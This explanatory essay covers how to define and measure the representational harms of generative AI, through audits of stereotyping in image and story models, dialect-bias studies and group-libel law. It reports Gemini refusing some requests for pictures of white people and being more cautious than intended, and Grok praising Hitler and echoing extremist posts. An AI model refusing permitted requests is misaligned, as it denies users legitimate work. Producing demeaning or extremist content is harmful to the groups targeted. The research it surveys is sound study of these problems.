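# How large are the representational harms of generative AI, and how do they compare with other AI risks?

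## What representational harm is and what it means to give it a size

Representational harm is the harm done by portraying a social group in a way that stereotypes or demeans it, or by leaving the group out. The term comes from research on fairness in machine learning. The harm has become a more common worry since generative AI arrived, because these systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, constantly describe and depict people. Researchers have repeatedly documented skewed outputs, but they agree much less on how bad the skew is and how it compares with an unfairly refused loan or a disaster that kills millions.

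Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, gave two image generators 25 prompts based on lecture topics from US university courses, ten times each. One prompt asked for a picture of a software engineer debugging a project. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 drew a man in all 20 images that showed one person debugging. It also drew a man in all 64 images of one person programming alone, and 62 of those men were light-skinned. Men make up about 74% of US computer science undergraduates, so a male majority would be accurate, but random draws from that population would yield 64 men in a row only about four times in a billion tries. The same model came close to parity, however, in its scenes of collaborative programming, which showed 114 men and 105 women.

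If one of these pictures harms a woman who sees it on a lecture slide, it does so through what it conveys about who belongs in the field. This is representational harm, and it can occur even though she has lost no grade, place or money. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or medical care. Entezami and colleagues also tested for allocative harm, where the opportunity was a role on a project team. They gave three language models class lists of 28 invented students to sort into teams. When a student's skills suited core development and interface design equally well, all three models were more likely to assign male names to core development, with odds between 1.4 and 2.8 times those for female names.

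Catastrophic harm means harm on the scale of mass death, economic collapse or permanent loss of human control, and neither half of the experiment involves harm close to that scale. "Catastrophic" describes how large a harm is, whereas "representational" and "allocative" describe how it occurs, so the size of a harm cannot be inferred from the label "representational" alone.

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, presented the distinction in "The Trouble with Bias", a 2017 keynote at the machine learning conference NIPS. She also wrote a conference paper on it that year, *The Problem With Bias*, with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. According to Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, she said in the keynote that a system does representational harm when it helps keep people of a certain race, gender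 or other identity in a lower position, whether or not anyone is withholding a resource. One of her examples was Google Photos labelling black people as gorillas. Another was Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up applicants may act on that association, so the portrayal can lead to a lost opportunity.

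Crawford's slides, as summarised by Packt Hub, describe representational harm as diffuse, hard to track and slow to act on attitudes and beliefs, whereas allocative harm is immediate, tied to a moment of decision and easy to count. For years researchers mostly studied allocative harm, and Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, describe representational harm as "a relative backwater". Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed the literature and identified five categories of harm, adding to these two poor quality of service, interpersonal harms and harms to social systems.

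### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Writers on representational harm long used "harm" sometimes for the output and sometimes for its effect on someone. Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) tried to separate these meanings in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who treated utterances as actions. When someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", Austin's theory distinguishes the words from what the speaker does in saying them, which is to make a request. He called this the illocutionary act. The result, such as the salt arriving, is the perlocutionary effect.

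On this account, a model's output is the act, and the harm is an effect of it. The harm is representational when the output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, an ordering of groups that gives some more power, status or opportunity than others. The harm is allocative when the system enacts such a hierarchy by distributing goods unequally or influencing who gets them. The model doesn't have to intend anything, because Corvi and colleagues locate the meaning of an output in how a human reader interprets it.

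They then define three kinds of act. Stereotyping treats members of a group as alike, and as different from other groups, because of some characteristic, and treats that characteristic as a mark of genuine membership. "Women are terrible at math" is an example, but so is praise for a "model minority". Demeaning lowers a group's standing by setting it apart from others, without making any trait a test of genuine membership. Examples include insults and comparisons with animals or small children. Erasure disregards differences that matter to people. For example, "There's no such thing as bisexuality" presents the range of sexualities as smaller than it is.

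The 64 images of male programmers fit this scheme awkwardly, because no single picture of a man at a keyboard stereotypes anyone and the pattern exists only across the set. Corvi and colleagues consider only individual text outputs and leave distributions for later work. Crawford classed patterns across a set separately, as under-representation. Her example was an image search for "CEOs" that returned one woman, at the very bottom of the page. Engelmann and Susser's survey of the field also covers such patterns. It describes some researchers who compare how often different groups appear with particular roles or traits, some who judge single outputs against a list of offences, and some who look for missing groups. It makes sense to treat a lopsided set of images as stereotyping in the aggregate, and as erasure where a group is missing entirely.

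### Where the harm lies

Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens when the model produces the output, while changes in what people believe or how they feel may come then or later. Taken literally, this makes every stereotyping output a harm, so harms can be measured by counting those outputs. That simplifies measurement, but the view is harder to apply to outputs that hardly anyone sees. Entezami and colleagues, for example, generated 500 images for their audit. If only the annotators who labelled the images had seen them, it would be hard to say what hierarchy they entrenched.

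The puzzle comes from two views of what makes a portrayal harmful. On what one might call the standing view, a demeaning portrayal wrongs people by treating them as less than equal, regardless of what they then feel or do. Lawyers use the term "dignitary harm" for this kind of injury to a person's standing as someone owed equal respect. On the effects view, a portrayal is harmful only to the extent that it makes something worse for someone. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) criticize writers on algorithms for conflating harms with wrongs, a confusion that has practical consequences here.

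Engelmann and Susser's view is close to the standing view. Drawing on theories of recognition from political philosophy, they argue that stereotyped outputs are a problem because they undermine equal status, and that greater accuracy would not fix this by itself. For example, they cite Safiya Noble's study of image search, in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women. These results roughly matched the US workforce but could still reinforce a status hierarchy.

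Accuracy is easier to test, and testing it reveals many distortions. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four older versions of the image model Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics and found that women, who are 48% of scientists, appeared in 1 to 18% of the scientist images. But women are 22% of programmers in the same statistics, so a model that matched that share would pass the accuracy test and still show men 78% of the time. Engelmann and Susser count an inaccurate portrayal as an injustice only when it helps to lower a group's position relative to others, so their test depends partly on the portrayal's effects.

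People who hold the effects view disagree about which effects count. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) surveyed the field's definitions and found that most pointed to observable behaviour, such as discrimination, abusive language or violence. They argue that the harm itself is a change in how people think and feel about a group, including their own, that can leave someone worse off, and that behaviour is only evidence of it. Their simplest case is a borrower whom an algorithm marks as a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. She suffers no allocative harm, but if the label is wrong and makes her think worse of herself, she has been harmed in a way that the bank's records won't show. They add that the same behaviour can have different mental causes. Hostility towards a group might come from stress or from pressure to conform, and counting hostile acts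 can't distinguish between them.

Psychologists already have questionnaires for much of this, and Chien and Danks match them to the harms. For example, they match the Social Phobia Inventory to the fear of confirming a stereotype and the Perceived Cohesion Scale to conflict inside a group. They also work through a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets only men, including Messi and Ronaldo. Beside each answer, they note what a researcher would need to find out, such as whether the user is now less likely to take up soccer or sees it as more male than before. They leave these questions open because answering them would require surveys before and after the conversation and perhaps years of follow-up.

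There is a good case for counting inner effects, because distress is bad for the person who feels it, whether or not an observer notices. Chien and Danks also suggest that representational harms may have consequences as dire as those of allocative harms, or worse, and name hate crimes and suicide. This claim about size is weaker because they give no measurement to support it.

The standing view and the effects view require different evidence. Someone who holds the standing view examines the outputs, their context and what they convey about the people in them. A viewer's indifference is weak evidence that an output is harmless, since an insult to a thick-skinned person is still an insult. Someone who holds the effects view needs to find a difference between people who saw the outputs and a comparison group that saw something else. Experimenters distinguish experiential harm, the distress or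 disrespect that people report, from pragmatic harm, a change in beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the group. Each approach picks up cases that the other misses. A bland lecture slide may insult nobody and still put a few women off programming. A slur in a private chat may have no effect on its only reader beyond contempt for it, but it is still a wrong on the standing view.

### What "magnitude" can mean

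Even when all the evidence is available, people who ask how large the harm is may be asking different questions. Some want to know whether it crosses a threshold. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), the designers of a measurement have to justify the point at which a harm becomes significant enough to warrant concern in its context, to separate trivial differences from substantial harms. Courts often decide in a similar way whether a statement reaches a severity threshold. A threshold suits the standing view, where the question is whether a wrong took place, but it doesn't help in choosing between two harms that both cross it.

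A rank order gives more information about the size of a harm. In FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses, annotators graded outputs as "somewhat" or "very" stereotyping or demeaning. The guidelines put remarks about a whole group ("Women are terrible at math") in the upper grade and remarks about one person ("Sally is terrible at math") in the lower. Corvi and colleagues object that these guidelines relied too much on annotators' subjective judgment. Annotators agreed that one joke built on an anti-gay slur was stereotyping or demeaning, but disagreed about how severe it was. Corvi and colleagues propose an alternative without grades, which also excludes the remark about Sally because it concerns only her and may be true. Their approach probably increases agreement, but it provides no information about degree. Even reliable grades give only an order, so they can't be used to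 work out how many "somewhat" demeaning outputs equal one "very" demeaning output.

To set a mild harm to very many people against a severe harm to a few, magnitude has to be a quantity that adds up across people. Philosophers call this adding aggregation, and they disagree about when it is legitimate. On the effects view the quantity has a simple form:

H = V × p × e × t × w

Here V is the number of times people view outputs of the relevant kind, which depends on how many people see them and how many each person sees. The variable p is the share of those outputs that carry the harmful portrayal, e is the average effect of viewing one harmful output, and t is how long that effect lasts. The weight w converts the effect, whether a shift in belief or a spell of distress, into a unit that can also measure other harms, such as the wellbeing-year. A wellbeing-year is one point of life satisfaction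 on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year.

Chien and Danks give the reason for multiplying the effect on each person by the number of people affected. They note that a tiny effect on one person's likelihood of applying for a job may call for no response, while the same effect across a group may call for a large one. In an invented example, if a million women each became a tenth of a percentage point less likely to apply, there would be about a thousand fewer applications, though hardly any of the women would notice a change. A threshold applied to each individual would count this as no harm. Conversely, a portrayal can badly discourage one person while barely changing the group's average.

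The multiplication relies on some large assumptions. One is that the thousandth picture of a male programmer has as much effect as the first. The effect might weaken with repetition, or it might grow, since people tend to take repeated statements as true (the illusory truth effect). Ignoring duration could cause a larger error, because an effect that lasts a year lasts almost 9,000 times as long as an equally strong one that fades in an hour.

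The effect per viewing also needs a baseline. An instructor without an image generator might have used a stock photograph, quite possibly of a man, in which case the model added little harm. Chien and Danks raise a moral version of this problem. If a model starts to draw more women as computer scientists, male viewers may lose some encouragement. That is a harm to men if the baseline is the status quo. Chien and Danks would instead use what people are justly entitled to as the baseline, and they think men were never entitled to the extra encouragement. The choice of baseline can therefore affect whether a change counts as a harm, as well as how large the effect is.

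Someone who holds the standing view can use the formula only after removing the effect and its duration, which leaves a number of wrongs and a weight for each. The result then depends almost entirely on the weight. Engelmann and Susser doubt that quantification suits the subject at all, because they consider questions of representation intrinsically qualitative. On the effects view, everything except the weight is at least in principle a matter of fact, though some of the facts are much easier to establish than others. The easiest is p, which requires only a model, a list of prompts and someone to count the results.

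## How often models produce stereotyped, demeaning or missing portrayals

Auditors prompt a model many times and record how groups appear in its outputs. They use these records to estimate p, the share of outputs that contain a harmful portrayal, but the estimate applies only to the prompts they chose.

### How an audit works

The auditor starts with prompts that leave the attribute under study open. "A photo of a teacher" doesn't mention gender, so the model has to supply one. Since the output differs from run to run, the auditor repeats each prompt, sometimes hundreds of times, and then labels the apparent group of every person who appears, by hand or with software. The share of women in the results means little by itself. The auditor needs a baseline to compare it with, which might be the census, the workforce in that occupation or simple equality. Dividing one share by the other gives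 a representation ratio:

R = (group's share of the outputs) / (group's share of the baseline)

A ratio of 1 means the group appears as often as in the baseline, and a ratio of 0.5 means half as often. For example, Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures of teachers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and their software classified 17 as women. Women make up 74% of teachers in the US labour statistics they used, so R = 0.17 / 0.74, or about 0.23. The same pictures give 0.17 / 0.50, or 0.34, against an equality baseline of 50%. The sampling error with 100 pictures is at most about ten percentage points either way, so chance can't explain either result.

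Which occupation looks more biased also depends on whether an audit uses a ratio or a gap in percentage points. Women are 22% of programmers in the same statistics, but none of the four models in the study drew women in more than 3% of its programmer pictures. That is a ratio of at most 0.14, which looks worse than the result for teachers. But the gap is only about 20 percentage points for programmers, against 57 for teachers.

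It is hard to choose the right workforce baseline for judging bias in generated images. The official category used for "scientist" combines physicists, about 20% female, with psychologists, about 75% female, but a picture of a scientist usually suggests a particular field. The right baseline also depends on the country. *BAFIS* (2026) compares images from German prompts with German employment statistics and reports no amplification of gender bias. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models showed a weaker male skew than the workforce.

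The skew revealed by artificially bare prompts, such as "a photo of a doctor", doesn't seem to disappear in more natural ones. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing people from 92 occupations in settings unrelated to their work. Across 66,240 images from four models, the scenery changed, but the gender cues, uniforms and tools of the trade mostly stayed the same.

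### Half a million stories

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, the largest of these audits, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. They wrote 100 prompts and ran each one 1,000 times on each model. The prompts covered school, work and personal relationships in the United States, and none of them named a race, gender or sexual orientation. Each of the 50 scenarios had one version that was neutral about power, such as a student who excels in a subject, and another that paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who helps a struggling student.

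The researchers inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. A fine-tuned language model extracted these details with about 98% precision on a test set of 4,600 stories. For race, they mainly used Florida voter records, in which 27 million people report their own race, and divided each name among races in proportion to the people who have it. A character called John counts as 88% white and one called Maria as 72% Latino. This is sensible for large numbers of characters, but it would count Black characters as mostly white if a model gave them names common among white people.

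The study measured omission with the representation ratio, which divides a group's share of characters in the neutral stories by its share of the US census population. White characters made up 71% to 84% of characters, depending on the model and setting, with a median ratio of 1.25 to 1.34. The median ratios for other racial groups ranged from 0.22, for Middle Eastern and North African characters in workplace stories, to 0.66. Women were slightly overrepresented, at 1.07. Non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10, and fewer than 3% of the romances involved a couple other than a man and a woman.

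To measure subordination, the researchers took the stories with two unequal roles and divided a group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones. In the school stories, characters named Maria were the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times, a ratio of about 37. Sarah was the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times, a ratio of 0.54. Maria was the struggling student in roughly 18% of the 75,000 school stories with unequal roles.

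People tend to quote a much larger figure from Shieh and colleagues, who report that some groups were "up to thousands of times" more likely to appear in subordinated portrayals than in empowering ones. Ratios this large depend on very small denominators. For example, they found that Claude 2.0 cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut that ratio from 1,380 to 460, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. Small denominators can also produce large ratios in a group's favour. PaLM 2 repeatedly chose Amari, a mostly Black name, for its star students, and across all models Amari was the star 1,251 times and the struggling student twice.

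The consistent direction of the disparity is a more robust result. The researchers calculated the ratio for each combination of model, setting, gender and race. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were disproportionately subordinate in 104 of 120 combinations, while white characters were in one of 30.

The third measure was stereotyping, which two of the researchers assessed by closely reading and coding a subset of the stories. They found several recurring plots. In one, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although it is her native language. In 12 of the 13 stories that mentioned an Inuit character, that character was a sick patient. Llama 2 wrote 32 stories about money with a non-binary character called Alex, who depended on a partner in every one. The researchers picked stories by name and keyword, so these examples show which stereotypes recur but not how often they appear in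 the whole collection.

Rates from close reading also depend heavily on what readers count. *TALES* (2025) reports that annotators found cultural misrepresentations in 88% of 540 generated stories about India. They marked over 2,900 passages, an average of more than five per story, but one was enough for a story to count toward the 88%. This is a reasonable way to find errors, but the resulting rate can't be compared with a rate of demeaning stories.

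### Whether newer models do better

The models that Shieh and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their ratios shouldn't be applied to current products. More recent work on image models shows uneven progress. Men appeared in 77% of the images that Gupta and Brown made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81% with the later SDXL, and 70% with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came closer to the workforce's actual gender balance for teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions.

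In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested image models including two from 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. They took stereotypes from existing datasets and turned each into a scene with three prompts. One prompt left the attribute open, one specified the stereotype and one specified its opposite. They kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes in which Qwen-Image, a Chinese model, leaned towards the stereotype when the prompt was open. Another AI model rated the pictures from 0 to 5 for stereotyping. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, Qwen-Image 3.39, the 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 3.22 and Nano Banana 2 3.16.

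These scores don't measure how often models stereotype in everyday use, because the researchers chose scenes that bring out stereotypes. The comparison between models is more useful. The researchers picked scenes that Qwen-Image handled badly, which should make the other models look better, yet GPT Image 2 still scored higher. It also matched the content of the prompt in 99.6% of its pictures, so following prompts more accurately didn't reduce stereotyping in details the prompts left unspecified. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of requests, and its average covers only the rest.

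Explicitly asking a model to depart from a stereotype often fails, at least with the older models. In the scenes where Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man every time.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) measured a different kind of skew, in how attractive generated faces are. The researchers tested 27 image generators from 2022 to 2026 with prompts that combined a racial or national group, a sex and an occupation, and never mentioned looks. Three automated scoring systems rated the attractiveness of the 51,300 faces, and all three placed Nigerian faces last. On the two main systems, white faces scored above Black faces in every generator, by 0.61 and 0.74 standard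 deviations on average. Scoring software might favour white faces, so the researchers also ran it on photographs of real people, where the gaps were 0.23 and 0.38. The software's own bias can therefore explain perhaps half of the gap, but not all of it.

The racial gap persisted in all nine generators from the big consumer platforms, including GPT Image 2. Alvero and colleagues also measured how far generated faces in general outscore real ones, and the results for newer models differ between automated scores and human ratings. Midjourney's excess shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8 on the automated scores, but it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale when 550 US adults rated the faces.

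Auditors test for dialect stereotypes with a method from linguistics called the matched guise. They give a model two sentences with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and ask what the speaker is like. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025, by having it choose three adjectives from a list for each sentence in 15 pairs. Five of its 45 choices for standard English were negative ("lazy", "dirty" or "stupid"), compared with 24 of 45 for African American English. The difference is large, but 15 pairs is very few, and some aren't well matched. For example, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", which differs in tone as well as dialect.

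Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, took 582,400 measurements on ten open-weight models. They recorded the probability that each model gave to words such as "shady" or "reliable" as descriptions of a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative words became more probable after sentences in African American English (d = 0.18) and Nigerian Pidgin (d = 0.12), but both effects were small. They were only modestly larger than the differences that appeared when the researchers replaced the dialect sentences with trivial ones, such as statements about liking red or liking blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable in the roommate test, which looks more like unfamiliarity with the dialect than like a stereotype.

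These two results may be closer than they look. A slight leaning in a model's probabilities can produce a lopsided tally when the model has to pick a few words from a short list. Comparing dialects directly seems to have a similar effect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, and the gap between dialects grew when both versions of a tweet appeared in the same prompt. Whether such leanings lead to biased decisions about tenants or job applicants is a separate question.

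Newer models do better on some tests and worse on others, so we can't assume that the 2023 figures still hold or that the problem has gone away.

### Two failures in public use

Audits look for steady tendencies. The two best-known failures of deployed products were of another kind, and they ran in opposite directions.

In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini app began to offer pictures of people, users found that it drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers and as founding fathers of the United States. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February. The company had overcorrected for the kind of skew that audits report. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly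 wrong, and that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

The pictures also show a weakness in the audits. An audit that measures images against equal representation would give a good score to a racially mixed platoon of German soldiers from 1943. Such a picture is historically absurd, and many people found it offensive, either because it put members of persecuted groups in the uniform of their persecutors or because it seemed to erase white people from history.

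On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white hatred in public replies to users of the social network X. xAI deleted posts and, a few days later, apologised. It said that a change to Grok's instructions, live for 16 hours, had led the chatbot to echo extremist posts from users.

The reach of both episodes is poorly known. X claimed about 600 million monthly users at the time, but that is only an upper limit on how many people saw the replies directly. Screenshots and news reports spread both failures far beyond the original users, usually with condemnation, and reading a slur in a critical news story is different from receiving it as a reply.

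The Grok episode lasted sixteen hours, or about 0.2% of a year. An audit in June would probably have missed it, and averaging it into a yearly rate would make it look negligible, although the individual posts were far more demeaning than a picture of a male programmer. Even without a sudden change, rare failures are hard to catch by sampling. If an auditor draws 1,000 outputs and finds no slur, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or three million slurs in a billion outputs. Steady skew is easy to measure, but it can last for years because no single output looks bad enough for anyone to complain about.

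### Why a count is not a measure of harm

An audit measures p on the auditor's prompts, but the harm depends on what people actually ask for and who sees the result. A ratio of 37 in stories about struggling students affects few readers if teachers rarely request such stories, though a single one could affect many if a publisher uses it in a textbook. A count also gives every output the same weight, whatever its effect on the people who see it.

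Some counts don't measure what they are supposed to measure. Dai and colleagues found that pictures rarely show sexual orientation, nationality, disability or social class clearly enough to classify. In those categories, the judge answered "neither" for more than 70% of the neutral pictures, so a low stereotype score may only mean that the stereotype is hard to see. They also note that many sentence pairs in their source datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, don't make clear which group or trait is being contrasted.

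For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who test products, most of them at technology companies. The practitioners knew of many public tools, but no more than two used any one tool, and five had found none they could use. One described a dataset for measuring gender bias whose examples often just contained gendered words. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because developers may have trained their models on the test questions. Others needed to test a workplace assistant and found only tests for general chat.

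One practitioner complained that a tool gives you a number, but you then have to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Several said they put off measuring harms they had no plan for fixing. That is understandable when time is short, but it means companies choose what to measure partly by what they can fix rather than by what is worst. We can't infer from the interviews how common these complaints are, because Harvey and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and few people responded.

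Statistical tests don't answer the practitioner's question, because with half a million measurements almost any difference is significant. A null baseline like the one that Abdullah and Orji used is better, since it separates a real effect from the noise of the method, but a real effect can still be trivial. Where triviality ends remains a matter of judgment. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* places validity, meaning that a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, ahead of reliability and ease of use, and offers a way to decide which differences belong in the count at all. The proposal separates morally arbitrary factors, written s, from morally decisive ones, written d, which can justify different treatment. An outcome is fair when

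F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for any two groups s and s′. Here F is the distribution of the benefit or harm b. In words, people who are alike in the respects that matter should have the same prospects, whatever their group.

Nothing in a request for a story about a struggling student justifies choosing Maria 37 times as often for that role as for the star. A request for German soldiers in 1943 does justify an unequal mix, because the historical setting is a decisive factor. The formula doesn't determine which factors are decisive, and people will disagree about that in harder cases, such as whether a picture of a programmer should reflect today's workforce. But an auditor who uses the formula has to state that choice openly, whereas a single bias score would hide it.

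## When the law treats an insult to a group as a harm

Judges in the United States and Europe have ruled on demeaning portrayals of groups for decades. An auditor can report a ratio without deciding whether it is bad enough to matter, but a judge has to rule for one side. The American term for defamation of a social group, rather than a named person, is group libel.

### The American case for group libel

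David Riesman made the best-known argument for punishing group libel in his 1942 article "Democracy and Defamation". Riesman, then a law professor and later a famous sociologist, was writing with the Nazis' slander of the Jews in mind. Libel law protected individuals against lies about themselves, but he saw a greater danger in lies about whole races and classes. He argued that because public opinion now controlled politics, people who wanted power had good reason to manipulate it through "calculated falsehood and vilification".

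Riesman's argument had its main success in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), where the U.S. Supreme Court's majority quoted him. In January 1950, Joseph Beauharnais, president of the White Circle League of America, had organised volunteers to hand out leaflets on Chicago street corners. In them he asked the city to halt the "invasion" of white neighbourhoods by black people, and warned of the "rapes, robberies, knives, guns and marijuana of the negro". An Illinois law of 1917 made it a crime to portray "depravity, criminality, unchastity, or lack of virtue" in citizens of any race or religion in a way that exposed them to contempt. The trial judge ruled that the leaflet broke this law and left the jury to decide only whether Beauharnais had published it. The jury found that he had, and he was fined $200, the maximum.

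The justices upheld the conviction five to four. Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, started from the accepted rule that a state may punish someone for falsely calling another person a rapist or a robber. He reasoned that a state could also punish the same charge against a group, as long as the restriction served a purpose, and he thought Illinois's long record of race riots gave it one. He added that legislators could reasonably believe that a man's job, his education and "the dignity accorded him" depend as much on his group's reputation as on his own merits.

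That sentence connects representational harm to both allocative and dignitary harm, but Frankfurter didn't claim it was true. He wrote that judges weren't competent to confirm or deny what social scientists said about the matter, and that it would be dogmatic to stop legislators from acting on it. He also admitted the weight of the argument that such laws would do no good.

Hugo Black dissented, joined by William Douglas. He argued that criminal libel had always dealt with "purely private feuds", and that extending it to "huge groups" turned it into a law about public debate. The statute covered films, plays and books, and Black thought it broad enough to criminalize selling some of the world's classics. Beauharnais had also been petitioning his city government, a right the First Amendment expressly protects. Black warned that other states could use similar laws to jail people who argued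 for racial equality, a realistic fear in 1952, when much of the South enforced segregation by law. He advised any minority that welcomed the ruling to remember the saying "Another such victory and I am undone." In a separate dissent, Stanley Reed objected that the statute was vague because nobody could say what it meant to portray a "lack of virtue" in a class of citizens.

*Beauharnais* was a criminal case. Private people who sue for damages face another obstacle, because American courts require a defamatory statement to be about the plaintiff, and membership of a large group isn't enough. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait*, also from 1952, staff of a Dallas department store sued over a book that made sexual insinuations about them. The court let the salesmen's claim proceed because there were only 25 of them, but dismissed the claim of the saleswomen, who numbered 382. One justification for the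 rule is that readers discount a sweeping statement when they think about any particular person. But the rule also means that nobody can sue for defamation over a lie about every woman or every Muslim, although it may affect far more people than a lie about 25 salesmen.

The Supreme Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but later decisions have left it with "little if any force", according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Beauharnais v. Illinois (1952)*. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the justices ended the rule that the First Amendment never protects libel. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), they protected even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), prosecutors had used a city ordinance against a teenager accused of burning a cross on a black family's lawn. The justices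 struck down the ordinance because it singled out hostile messages about race, religion and gender.

More recent cases support the same conclusion, and several appear in *Beauharnais v. Illinois*, a page by the free speech organisation FIRE. The Supreme Court protected the Westboro Baptist Church's hateful picketing in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) and struck down a ban on trademarks that disparage people in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, it refused to decide which speech to protect by weighing the speech's value against its harm to society. American judges therefore seldom have to assess how much harm a demeaning portrayal does, because even a large harm wouldn't usually change the result.

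*American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985) is the clearest example. Indianapolis had passed an ordinance, based on the work of the feminist writers Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, that treated pornography as sex discrimination and defined it as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures or words. Frank Easterbrook, writing for a federal appeals court, accepted the city's premise. He wrote that "depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate subordination" and that women's subordinate status leads to lower pay and violence. But he struck the ordinance down. He reasoned that the harm only showed pornography's power as speech, and that the city was choosing between viewpoints because it allowed explicit material that showed women as equals but banned material that showed them as subordinates. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1986 without an opinion.

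In *Hudnut*, Easterbrook accepted the premise that portrayals do serious harm. He explained in a footnote that the studies conflicted and were hard to interpret, and that he accepted the premise because judges must defer to legislators on disputed facts. Frankfurter had done much the same, so neither opinion is independent evidence of the size of the harm.

### Waldron's argument and the replies to it

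The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron revived the case for group libel laws in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). Most people go to work, take their children to school and walk into shops without wondering whether others there will accept them as equals. Waldron calls this confidence an assurance, and he considers it a public good, like clean air, that a society maintains through countless small acts by ordinary people. In his view, a poster that depicts a minority as criminals or vermin attacks the assurance because it signals to members of the group that they can't count on their neighbours, and to other bigots that they aren't alone.

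For Waldron, the injury is to dignity, meaning a person's basic social standing. He separates it from offence and doesn't think the law should protect people's feelings. He also compares hate speech to car exhaust. One car does no measurable damage, yet governments regulate every car because the fumes add up. This comparison adds a cumulative element to the standing view of representational harm, and it would explain how a portrayal could matter even if no single viewer could point to a loss.

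The most serious reply appeals to free speech. Ronald Dworkin argued that a democracy may force people to obey laws against discrimination only if they had a chance to speak against those laws, however hatefully. In his view, a state that silences a bigot loses some of its right to make him serve everyone in his restaurant. Waldron answers that legitimacy is a matter of degree, and that a well-drafted law leaves people free to express the same opinion in less abusive terms. For example, the English offence of stirring up religious hatred covers only threatening words or behaviour, and the statute expressly protects criticism and ridicule of religion.

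Careful drafting also partly answers Reed's complaint about vagueness, since "threatening" gives people clearer notice of what is banned than "lack of virtue" does. But the English offence of stirring up racial hatred also covers "abusive or insulting" words, and someone still has to decide which words are insulting.

Waldron's case is weaker on the evidence. Robert Mark Simpson argued in 2013 that Waldron hadn't shown how much hate speech contributes to keeping some groups below others, compared with other causes. Waldron's answer is partly conceptual. He thinks it is a mistake to look only for later consequences of the poster, such as a riot, because publishing it is already an attack on the assurance. That reasonably explains why the poster is a wrong, but an attack can fail. If a woman's neighbours all tear the posters down, she may end up more confident of her standing than before. How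 much assurance a given portrayal destroys is an empirical question, and the pollution comparison depends on the answer, because governments regulate exhaust based on measurements.

### The European severity threshold

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states, so the person who made the insulting statement isn't a party to the case. The applicant argues that national courts should have provided a remedy and didn't. Applicants usually rely on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, often together with Article 14, which forbids discrimination. National courts have to balance these rights against the speaker's freedom of expression under Article 10.

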